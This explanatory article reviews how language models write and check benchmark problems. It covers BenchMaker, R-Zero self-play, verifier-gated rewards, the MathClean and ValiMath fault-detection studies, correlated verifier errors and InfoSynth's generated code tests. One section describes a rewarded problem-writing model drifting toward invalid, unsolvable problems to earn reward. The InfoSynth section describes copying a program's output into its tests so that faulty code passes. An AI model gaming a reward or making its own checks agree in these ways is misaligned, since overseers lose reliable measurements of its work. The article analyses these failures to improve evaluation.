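They first tried this judge on MATH, a human-written set of competition problems, and treated every reference answer in it as correct. The judge gave lower scores to harder problems, which were longer and led it to write longer analyses, giving it more chances to make mistakes. Once they held the length of the analysis constant, difficulty and problem length no longer had significant effects. They therefore used a regression to remove the effect of analysis length from every score, then rescaled the results so that the human-written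 benchmark scored 1.

A faithfulness of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that 10% of the references are wrong, and a generated test can score above 1. The correction may also hide real faults. A judge may write a long analysis because a question is confusing, so removing the effect of length removes part of the evidence that the question is faulty.

BenchMaker's imitation of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had a high score of 1.032, but one of its printed samples has a doubtful reference answer. In the sample, Mark wins an award and forgets to thank his sister Lily, who organised the event that earned it. The solver must choose Lily's most likely reply. In all four options, she congratulates Mark and then mentions that she feels overlooked. The reference answer is C, but nothing in the story makes it more likely than the other three.

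### Scores before and after each check

Yuan and colleagues added the parts of BenchMaker one at a time and generated a version of MATH at each stage. The error rate below is the average for 12 models on the hardest fifth of the questions. The correlation is between those models' scores on the generated test and their scores on MATH itself.

| Version | Faithfulness | Error rate, hardest fifth | Correlation with MATH | Cost per question |
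|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.665 | 63.5% | 0.687 | $0.002 |
| With methods for variety | 0.623 | 62.8% | 0.778 | $0.003 |
| With step-by-step checking | 0.924 | 55.7% | 0.803 | $0.003 |
| With comparison of conflicting answers | 1.019 | 51.5% | 0.838 | $0.004 |
| With hard questions as examples | 0.994 | 68.3% | 0.882 | $0.005 |
| Complete BenchMaker | 0.930 | 76.8% | 0.935 | $0.005 |

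Step-by-step checking made by far the largest difference and cost almost nothing. As the two checks were added, the tested models' error rate on the hardest questions also fell, by about 11 points in total. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong reference answers had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Alternatively, the checks may have made the questions easier, because a model is more likely to discard a problem that it has trouble verifying.

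Faithfulness fell again, from 1.019 to 0.930, when BenchMaker began aiming for harder problems. But the correlation with MATH kept rising, so close agreement with a human-made test is not evidence that the reference answers are right.

The only human check covers the finished system. In a random sample of 80 questions, three had the wrong reference answer and three had no correct option, so 7.5% were faulty. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 3% to 16%. Qwen-Plus flagged a similar number, five, but only three of those were among the six that people had found, and the reviewers considered the other two sound.

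Across the 12 models, the correlation with the human-made test was 0.967 for MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 0.958 for HellaSwag. These correlations are high, but the models ranged from the early Vicuna chatbots to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Plus, and almost any reasonable test would put models that differ so much in ability in roughly the right order. BenchMaker's questions cost half a cent each, so a set of 500 costs about $2.50. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o raised the cost to 8.4 cents a question without improving faithfulness, which was 0.918.

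### How much confidence a comparison deserves

Because some references will be wrong, Yuan and colleagues derive a formula for how confident one can be that the model with the higher score is really better. It uses these quantities:

- N is the number of problems.
- K is the share of faulty problems, the same quantity as e in the formula for measured accuracy.
- ā and b̄ are the measured accuracies of models A and B, where A has the higher score.
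- E[a] and E[b] are their accuracies on sound problems.
- p is the chance that a model matches the reference on a faulty problem. This is the earlier s, but here it must be the same for both models.

When p is the same for both models, faulty references multiply the gap between their scores by 1 − K, as shown earlier, so the gap on sound problems is

E[a] − E[b] = (ā − b̄) / (1 − K)

The next step is to compare this gap with the variation expected by chance. A score ā on N problems has a variance of about ā(1 − ā)/N. If the two scores vary independently, their variances add. Dividing the gap by its standard deviation gives

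z = (ā − b̄)√N / √(ā(1 − ā) + b̄(1 − b̄))

K has disappeared, because the factor 1 − K stretches the gap and its standard deviation equally. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, the confidence that A is better is Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. (The paper prints 1 − Φ(z), but that is the p-value, which gets smaller as A's lead grows.)

Suppose A scores 80% and B scores 76% on 500 problems. Then

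z = 0.04 × 22.36 / √(0.16 + 0.1824) = 1.53

and Φ(1.53) is about 0.94, so the confidence that A is better is 94%. If 7.5% of the problems are faulty, the estimated gap on sound problems is 0.04/0.925, or 4.3 points. The confidence is still 94%.

Wrong references still do harm. K cancels only once the scores are known, and wrong references bring the scores closer together. Suppose two models' accuracies on sound problems are 80% and 76%, but 30% of the references are wrong and neither model matches them. The measured scores are then 56% and 53.2%, z falls to 0.89 and the confidence drops to 81%. The benchmark would need more problems to separate the two models.

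The two scores usually don't vary independently, because both models answer the same problems and tend to succeed on the same ones. The gap between the scores therefore varies less than the formula assumes, so the formula errs on the side of caution. In the example, suppose that only A is right on 50 problems and only B is right on 30. A test that uses only these 80 problems gives z = 20/√80 = 2.24 and a confidence of nearly 99%.

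### When the author and the tested model are related

The assumption that p is the same for both models matters much more. If A and B match faulty references at different rates, p_A and p_B, the gap on sound problems becomes

E[a] − E[b] = (ā − b̄ − K(p_A − p_B)) / (1 − K)

Models A and B again score 80% and 76%, with K = 7.5%. If A comes from the same family as the model that wrote the test and matches 60% of the test's faulty references, while B matches 10%, shared mistakes account for 3.75 of the four points between them. The correction leaves a gap of 0.27 points, and the confidence falls from 94% to 54%.

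Such differences are plausible because related models share more of their mistakes. Choosing models from different companies doesn't rule them out, because the features that Kim and colleagues examined, including developer, architecture and size, explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement on wrong answers, depending on the dataset. *Silencer* found that some models score lower than expected on model-written tests in general, so these tests can also understate a model's ability.

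BenchMaker's results can't settle the matter, because GPT-4o mini was not among the 12 models tested. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly by having six models write tests that a panel of ten then took. Models usually had a modest advantage on tests written by their own family, though its size varied between subjects. This is only partly reassuring, because *BenchBench* had already removed questions that automatic checks flagged as faulty, and shared mistakes would have mattered most in those questions.

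The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) argues that errors in its model-written reference answers affect all models equally and so don't change the rankings. As evidence, it reports that small models outscored frontier models on fewer than 0.1% of questions. It treats this figure as an upper limit on systematic errors in the references, reasoning that a small model might repeat a mistake that a stronger one corrects. But if every model repeats the mistake, or every model corrects it, the small models gain no advantage and the error isn't counted.

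### Why a rewarded author drifts towards invalid problems

BenchMaker only prompts its author to write harder questions. Self-play training goes further and rewards the author for them. One model writes problems, another attempts them, and the author earns more when the solver fails. In the simplest version the reward is

R = 1 − Acc

where Acc is the share of the solver's attempts that match the author's answer. A sound problem that the solver gets right three times in ten earns 0.7. A problem with a wrong reference answer, or no answer at all, earns 1 because the solver never matches it. Training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely, so the author drifts towards invalid problems without any intention to cheat. They are also much easier to write than problems that are both sound and hard.

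R-Zero, a widely used self-play method, does not reward the question-writing model for questions the solver always fails. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. The reward is highest when about half the attempts agree. But ambiguous questions also split the solver's answers, so they can be rewarded too. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol assess 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero training. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

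R-Zero then filters the questions, keeping those on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions that passed were valid, which means that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's reference answers fell from 79% to 63% during training.

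To test whether the invalid questions hurt performance, Li and colleagues trained a small model on two versions of the same set. Both versions contained 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original and repaired in the second version. The model averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks when trained on the repaired set and 46.5% when trained on the original.

### Putting a verifier into the reward

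Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, add a third party. The author submits a problem together with its solution, and a verifier accepts or rejects the pair. The reward becomes

R = V × (1 − Acc)

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the pair and 0 if it doesn't. An invalid problem now earns nothing, however often the solver fails, and the only way to a high reward is a sound problem that the solver finds hard.

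This works only if the verifier rarely accepts invalid pairs. Suppose it accepts all sound pairs and a share q of invalid ones. An invalid pair that the solver never matches then gets an average reward of q, while a sound problem with solver accuracy Acc gets 1 − Acc. Invalid pairs are therefore rewarded more whenever q is greater than 1 − Acc. If the author can write only easy sound problems, which the solver gets right 90% of the time, this happens once the verifier accepts more than 10% of invalid pairs. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) likewise concludes that the rate at which this kind of gate accepts bad problems determines whether self-play training collapses.

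Lai and colleagues first tested the method on indefinite integrals, where an almost perfect verifier exists. The author picks a function, differentiates it and presents the derivative as the problem. For example, it might start from

F(x) = (x − arctan x) / (1 + x²)

and ask for the integral of

f(x) = (2x arctan x − x²) / (1 + x²)²

Integrating f to find F is hard, but differentiating F to check the pair is routine, and the algebra program SymPy does it automatically.

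The author model was unreliable even when it started from the answer. It was Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been trained on examples of how to write such problems, but only 30.6% of its pairs passed the check at the start of self-play. The rest had a wrong antiderivative or were badly formatted. The model learned to write valid problems before it learned to write hard ones. After 50 training steps, 65.2% of pairs passed, but the valid problems had become slightly easier for the solver. By step 200, 75.5% passed, and the solver's success rate on the valid problems had fallen from 42.0% to 17.6%.

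A separate verifier can also keep problems that no solver gets right. R-Zero can't do this because it takes its reference answers from the solver. With the new method, sound problems that no attempt solved made up 4.6% of the author's output in the first round and 8.7% in the third.

### What the comparisons show about the verifier

Lai and colleagues compared the methods by testing each solver on integration problems after training. On the hardest test, built from competition problems, the untrained model solved 28.8%. Three rounds of R-Zero raised the score to 30.5%, while three rounds with the verifier raised it to 51.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without self-play reached 38.8%, so generating unverified problems gave a worse result than generating none.

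The comparison doesn't isolate the verifier, because R-Zero differs in other ways. One ablation rules out the simpler explanation that the gain came from the example problems used to prepare the author. Adding these problems to ordinary training raised the competition score to 42.9%, but the new method reached 45.4% in its first round. Over all the integration tests, the first-round lead was 5.9 points.

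General mathematics has no check equivalent to differentiation, so a language model acts as verifier. In that setting, the method beat ordinary training with the same kind of examples by only 1.5 points. The weaker verifier may partly explain the small lead, though the subjects also differ. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge can accept subtle errors and underspecified problems, and they claim exact validity only for the integrals.

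One of their printed examples of a hard generated problem shows another weakness. The original problem gives two facts about a triangle with sides a, b and c opposite the angles A, B and C:

tan((B − C)/2) tan(A/2) = 1/29

tan((C − A)/2) tan(B/2) = 1/27

The problem asks for tan((A − B)/2) tan(C/2). The author's supposedly harder version adds the condition a/13 = b/15. But by the law of tangents, the first given expression equals (b − c)/(b + c) and the second equals (c − a)/(c + a), so the sides are already in the ratio 13 : 15 : 14. The new condition is redundant and makes the problem easier, because the answer equals (a − b)/(a + b), which follows directly from the condition as −2/28, or −1/14.

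The problem is sound but easier than the one it came from, and the judge's instructions did not require it to be harder. The small solver still failed it on every attempt. Either the solver hadn't learned the identity, or the stored answer is wrong, but the paper doesn't print that answer. A validity check also can't prevent other kinds of false difficulty. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly because they became longer.

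### Generated tests that people have checked

Few builders of generated tests have people check a random sample. BenchBench reports the share of questions rejected for each of the six models that wrote them, from 3.5% for GPT-5-mini to 14.1% for a Qwen3 model. The rejections were based on format rules and other models' judgments, so these rates measure what automatic checks caught, not how many wrong reference answers remained. Models with more rejected questions also tended to write questions that separated strong solvers from weak ones less well (correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues infer that many tests look hard because they are faulty, though a correlation across six models is weak evidence.

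Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) do report a human check in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. Their system, FLAME, writes multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the author and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the verifier. As with the integrals, the author starts from the solution. It lays out a chain of steps, each applying a concept from the chapter, and then writes a question that the chain answers. The verifier only has to check each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. If it finds a fault, the author repairs the question and the checks begin again.

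An expert in each field independently solved about a tenth of the questions, chosen at random, and compared the answers. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each true rate.

| Generated test | Faulty questions in random sample | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker | 6 of 80 | 7.5% | 3% to 16% |
| FLAME, machine learning | 3 of 100 | 3% | 1% to 9% |
| FLAME, corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
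| FLAME, personal finance | 0 of 22 | 0% | 0% to 15% |

FLAME's references look better, but we can't tell from the comparison which part of its design is responsible, because it uses far stronger models than GPT-4o mini, works from textbooks and covers different subjects. Its 1,854 questions cost $515 to generate, or about 28 cents each, more than 50 times BenchMaker's price per question. The human check took about 24 minutes a question, or 118 hours in all.

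Islam and colleagues also had the experts examine 88 questions on which Gemini 3.1 Pro's or Claude Opus 4.6's answer differed from the reference, since a strong model's answer may be the correct one. Only two of the 88 references were wrong. But the same two models wrote and verified the test. If both had missed a mistake while building a question, they would probably repeat it when answering, which would keep the question out of this sample. The random sample doesn't depend on the models' answers, so it is the better guide to how many references are wrong.

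## MathClean, ValiMath and verifier studies: how well models catch faulty problems and answers

The systems described so far rely on models to notice faulty problems and wrong reference answers. Two rates measure how well a model does this. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Both matter, because a verifier that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. To measure these rates, researchers need problems and answers that people have already labelled as sound or faulty.

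### MathClean: faults made to order

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *MathClean*, produced the faults deliberately. They started from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH, and prompted an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, to write new versions with one specific fault each. Graduate students then checked whether each question was faulty and what was wrong with it. The finished set has 2,000 sound questions and 2,000 faulty ones, with 500 of each kind of fault:

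- unclear or ungrammatical wording
- a missing condition or diagram
- conditions that contradict each other
- an unrealistic situation

A separate part of MathClean tests whether models can catch wrong answers. The answers came from four models of very different ability, which were given newly written questions. The annotators kept 2,000 sound questions with one answer each and marked 610 of the answers (30.5%) as wrong. Just over half of the wrong answers used a faulty method or left out a case, and most of the rest contained a calculation error.

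Some of the faults in the questions would not invalidate a reference answer. One question about two children in a skipping competition is unrealistic because one child completes 1.5 more skips than the other, and half a skip is impossible. The question still has a definite answer, an average of 14.875 skips per round.

A contradiction is more serious and can be hard to spot. Another question describes a quadrilateral ABCD with AB = 8, BC = 4, CD = DA = 10 and an angle of 60° at D. It adds that angle BAC is either 30° or 45°, and asks for the area. Triangle CDA is equilateral, so AC = 10. The three sides of triangle ABC then fix the angle:

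cos BAC = (8² + 10² − 4²) / (2 × 8 × 10) = 0.925

The angle is therefore about 22°, which contradicts the question. OpenAI's o1 correctly found AC = 10 but never calculated the angle, and judged the question sound. Comparing different solvers' answers might not expose this fault either, because every solver that ignores the impossible condition gets the same area, √231 + 25√3.

Liang and colleagues report each model's accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted items that are sound with the share of sound items that are accepted. These two scores determine the detection and false alarm rates. The table shows the most accurate model on each task (o1-preview tied with Gemini on the harder answers) and two other models for the simple answers.

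| Task | Model | Accuracy | Faulty items caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.3% | 67% | 14% |
| Harder questions | o1-mini | 77.0% | 70% | 16% |
| Simple answers | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.4% | 46% | 8% |
| Simple answers | GPT-4o | 80.8% | 49% | 11% |
| Simple answers | o1-preview | 75.4% | 63% | 21% |
| Harder answers | o1-preview | 77.3% | 76% | 22% |

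Accuracy alone is misleading here because 637 of the 800 simple answers were right, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 79.6% without catching any mistakes. Only three of the 19 systems that Liang and colleagues tested scored higher. The most accurate, Qwen2.5-72B, missed more than half of the wrong answers. o1-preview caught more of them but was less accurate overall because it also rejected a fifth of the right answers.

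These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are out of date.

### ValiMath: checking a question in five stages

Shen, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, built a harder set, ValiMath, and a procedure for checking its questions. ValiMath has 2,147 questions from a pool of 10,000 that a model had generated. Human annotators labelled 1,299 of them sound and 848 faulty. The procedure has five stages, and a question must pass them all:

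1. The verifier looks for text that doesn't belong in a problem, such as "please rewrite" or the answer itself.
2. It checks spelling, grammar and the formatting of formulas.
3. It splits the problem into separate conditions and compares each with mathematical definitions. A square with an area of −325 square metres fails here.
4. It looks for conditions that contradict each other.
5. It checks whether the conditions are enough to reach the answer.

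As the verifier, OpenAI's o4-mini was 73.3% accurate when it judged each question as a whole and 79.2% accurate with the five stages. The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that o4-mini caught 582 of the 848 faulty questions without the stages and 584 with them, while the number of sound questions it rejected fell from 307 to 182. With DeepSeek-R1, the stages instead raised the detection rate from 70% to 84% and left the false alarm rate at 31%.

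Shen and colleagues then removed one stage at a time, again using o4-mini, and measured precision, the share of accepted questions that are sound. Removing the language check lowered precision the most, from 80.9% to 74.5%. Removing any other stage lowered it by between 0.7 and 2.5 points. The drop was only two points for the search for contradictions, although contradictions were the most common fault, with 300 cases. Removing the last stage, the check for missing information, lowered precision slightly but raised the F1 score from 83.4% to 83.9%, because that check had also rejected sound questions.

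Stray instructions and language errors account for 262 of the 848 faulty questions, so ValiMath partly measures proofreading. A misspelt question can still have a correct reference answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, introduces a test of how well models find errors in research mathematics and notes that they tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos.

Newer models have done better on plainly impossible problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound problem and a version made impossible by changing a value or an assumption. Three recent models, given no warning that a problem might be flawed, failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies (13%). Yang and Wang later retested four models, this time telling them they could answer "flawed"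 and asking them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the sound ones.

Faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than authors' accidental mistakes. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes questions its reviewers rejected as flawed, to test whether models recognise an ill-posed problem or confidently answer it. A model earns credit on these questions for pointing out the flaw and loses it for giving a definite answer.

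### Self-verification and verification across families

Detection also depends on whose mistakes the verifier is checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The models judged whether answers were correct when the answers were their own, came from other models in the same family, or came from models in other families.

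Lu and colleagues compared the arrangements using a measure they call verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the solver's answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, so the gain is 22 points. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

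Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers and generally largest when they checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. BenchMaker has one model write, solve and check every question, so it uses the least favourable arrangement.

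The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already done so while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Verification helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

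Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, which may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, whereas weak ones often contradict themselves. As models improve, fewer of their reference answers should be wrong, but a verifier will probably miss a larger share of the wrong ones.

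Problem difficulty had more effect on wrongful rejections. In 39% of those on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

These studies favour a verifier from another model family, but it must also be capable. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, was no better than the Claude model at reviewing the work.

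### Is verifying easier than solving?

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether checking a proof is so much easier than writing one that a modest model can verify a stronger model's work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, and judged 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as incorrect.

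Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On most problems, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

But the comparison favours verification. Suppose six of the ten steps in a solution are correct. A verifier that accepts every step without checking agrees with the mathematicians on those six, so it scores 60%, the same as the solver. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

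The results for all 29 verifiers also suggest that checking hard proofs takes considerable ability. Pandit and colleagues report averages of two rates, the share of correct steps accepted and the share of errors caught, and both rates can be recovered from these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 88% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44% of the errors, and the older GPT-4.1 caught only 14% because it accepted almost everything. Weak verifiers typically failed in this way, so a builder who used one and counted only rejected items could wrongly conclude that a benchmark was sound.

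### Surprise as a sign of error

Instead of asking a second model for a verdict, one can measure how much an answer surprises it. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. For an answer of T tokens to which the second model gives probabilities p₁ to p_T, the measure is

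surprise = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

If every token has a probability of one quarter, the surprise is 4. The measure takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text. It can also expose a confident mistake, which a model's uncertainty about its own answer can't do.

Gorbett and Jana scored each method by how often it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73 and the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. With OLMo-7B as the first model and Qwen2.5-7B, a similarly sized model from a different developer, as the second, surprise scored 0.90 and uncertainty 0.50. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the model pairs that Gorbett and Jana highlight scored only 0.65 to 0.70.

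All the models had at most eight billion parameters, so these scores may not hold for stronger ones. Methods in which the second model writes its own answer scored higher but needed 10 to 100 times as much computation. A benchmark's builder needs to check each reference answer only once, so the extra computation will usually be worthwhile. Surprise is more useful for choosing which problems to check first in a very large set.

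### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three solvers each get 10% of problems wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of problems. But if one shared misconception causes half of each solver's errors, all three make that mistake on the same 5% of problems, so they are all wrong about 50 times as often.

A shared misconception also makes a majority vote less reliable. At least two of the three solvers are wrong on 2.8% of problems if their errors are independent, and on 5.8% if they share the misconception. With independent errors, increasing the number of solvers to 15 would reduce the majority's error rate to about 0.003%. But adding solvers who have the same misconception can't bring the rate below 5%.

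The shared misconception makes even unanimous agreement much weaker evidence. If the solvers are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of problems and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so at most about one unanimous answer in 730 is wrong. With the misconception, all three are right on 80.8% and all three are wrong on 5%, so they agree more often, but about one unanimous answer in 17 is wrong.

ValiMath's results show that verifiers' misses are far from independent. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 137 of the 848 faulty questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 166. They both accepted 95 of the same questions, compared with about 27 expected if their misses were independent. A panel of five models unanimously accepted 54, compared with about two expected from independent misses at the models' individual rates. A few of these 54 may be sound questions that the annotators mislabelled, since models that correctly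 accept such a question all appear to make the same mistake.

One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent voters a panel is worth. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N voters who are right, when each is right with probability p and the average correlation between voters is ρ:

variance = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

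If the voters are independent, ρ = 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/N. A panel of N correlated voters therefore has the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. *LLMs as a Jury* measured error correlations of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between families. At 0.47, four models are equivalent to 1.7 independent voters, and an unlimited number to only 2.1. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' rough estimates of quantities had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect labels made little difference.

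These numbers measure how much the vote varies, not its accuracy, which depends on the subject. When all four models in *LLMs as a Jury* agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a science benchmark. On 4% of a set of olympiad problems, all four agreed on an answer that didn't match the key, although the key may be wrong in some of those cases.

Repeated votes from one model are even less useful. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered GPQA questions 50 times each. When at least 40 of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Pandit and colleagues found almost no improvement from combining up to 16 quick judgments from a small open model, but letting the same model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

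A builder who treats every vote as independent evidence can also see differences that aren't there. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared AI systems using the votes of several model judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant winner, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

A verifier's overall accuracy matters less than how likely it is to repeat the mistakes in the reference answers. Suppose 50 reference answers in a set of 1,000 are wrong. A verifier that repeats 60% of those mistakes can expose at most 20 of them, while one that repeats 20% can expose up to 40. The second may be the better choice even if it makes more mistakes on the other problems, because a reviewer can dismiss false alarms but won't see errors that the verifier doesn't flag.

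### How many flags are right

How many false alarms a reviewer has to dismiss depends on how common wrong reference answers are. Let e be the reference error rate, d the verifier's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. The precision of a flag, meaning the chance that a flagged reference is really wrong, is

precision = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)

Take 1,000 problems with e = 5%, d = 80% and f = 10%. The verifier flags 40 of the 50 wrong references and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or 30%, are right. With the same detection rate, precision changes as follows:

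| Reference error rate | Precision if f = 10% | Precision if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 95% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 45% |

When errors are rare, lowering the false alarm rate raises precision far more than catching the last few errors does. In the example, raising d from 80% to 100% would increase precision only from 30% to 34%.

Tests such as MathClean and ValiMath contain many more faulty items than most benchmarks do, so a larger share of a verifier's flags are correct there. GPT-4o flagged 151 of MathClean's simple answers, and 80 of those flagged (53%) were wrong. At the same detection and false alarm rates, only 19% of its flags would be correct in a set where 5% of the reference answers were wrong. Requiring two verifiers to agree doesn't solve the problem. When DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rejected a ValiMath question, it was faulty 70% of the time, but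 this would fall to 16% if only 5% of the questions were faulty.

Precision can be even lower in practice. Of the 88 FLAME references that a strong model disputed, only two were wrong.

Acting on flags without review can therefore make a benchmark worse. If a program replaced every flagged reference in the example with the verifier's answer, it would correct at most 40 errors and introduce 95, raising the reference error rate from 5% to at least 10.5%. Deleting the flagged problems is safer, since it leaves 10 wrong references among 865 problems, or 1.2%. But it also discards 95 sound problems. Many of these will be hard, because verifiers reject correct answers most often on hard problems.

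Reviewing the flagged problems avoids both losses and takes much less time than reviewing everything. At the 24 minutes per question that FLAME's experts needed, 135 problems take 54 hours and all 1,000 take 400. The 10 errors that the verifier missed remain in the set. The flags don't show how many errors were missed, so people also have to check a random sample of the accepted problems to estimate the number.

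## InfoSynth, HardTests and TCGBench: when generated tests are the answer key

Programming benchmarks still depend on reference answers that may be wrong, although running a submitted program instead of judging it seems to avoid many of these difficulties. The stored outputs that a submission must match usually come from a reference program that the author believes is correct. The reference answer to a programming problem is therefore a program plus a set of tests, and language models now often write both.

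### Wrong outputs and missing tests

Suppose the problem is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and someone writes this:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

The program sorts the numbers and returns the last but one, which is wrong if the largest number appears twice.

| Input | Correct output | Output of this program |
|---|---|---|
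| 4, 9, 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 3 | 3 | 5 |

If this is the reference program, the third test stores 5 as its expected output. A submission normally has to pass every test, so a correct one fails the problem. A submission with the same mistake passes, but the benchmark's scores will still be too low unless many models share that mistake.

Now suppose the reference program is correct and the faulty program is a submission. If the benchmark has only the first two tests, every expected output is right but neither test exposes the mistake, so the submission passes and its score is too high.

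Adding tests catches more wrong submissions, but each new test may itself have a wrong expected output. If every expected output had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of problems with ten tests and about 40% of problems with 50 tests would contain at least one error.

### InfoSynth: one model writes the solution and the tests

For *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o writes Python problems along with their solutions and tests. The model starts from either the simple exercises in MBPP or problems from the practice site LeetCode. It makes a problem easier or harder, replaces it with a similar one, or combines several into one.

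The model then writes a solution and a set of tests in response to a single prompt. Each test gives an input and the expected output. The system runs the solution on the tests and returns the results to the model, along with all its earlier attempts. The model can revise the solution, the tests or both. After three or five rounds, the system drops any problem whose solution still fails a test. Over five rounds, the number of solutions that passed their tests rose by 20%, with little gain after the third.

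The model writes the expected results itself instead of copying them from the program's output, so it has to reach each answer twice, once in code and once directly. This exposes many mistakes. Garg and colleagues found that the model often wrote a correct program but got the expected number wrong. One example is the Delannoy numbers, which count the paths from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner using steps right, up or diagonally. The code is only a few lines long, but the value for a 10-by-10 grid, 8,097,453, is hard to work out without running the program.

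The repair step weakens this check. When the program and a test disagree, the model can correct whichever is wrong, but it can also copy the program's output into the test. The two then agree even if the program is faulty.

Most generated problems were removed, leaving between 163 and 570 of the roughly 1,000 in each of six sets (16% to 57%). The paper's table labels these as the numbers removed, but they must be the numbers kept, because one model's score of 22.70%, for example, is 37 out of 163. Problems that combined several already combined problems were especially likely to fail, because the model tried to satisfy their conditions one at a time.

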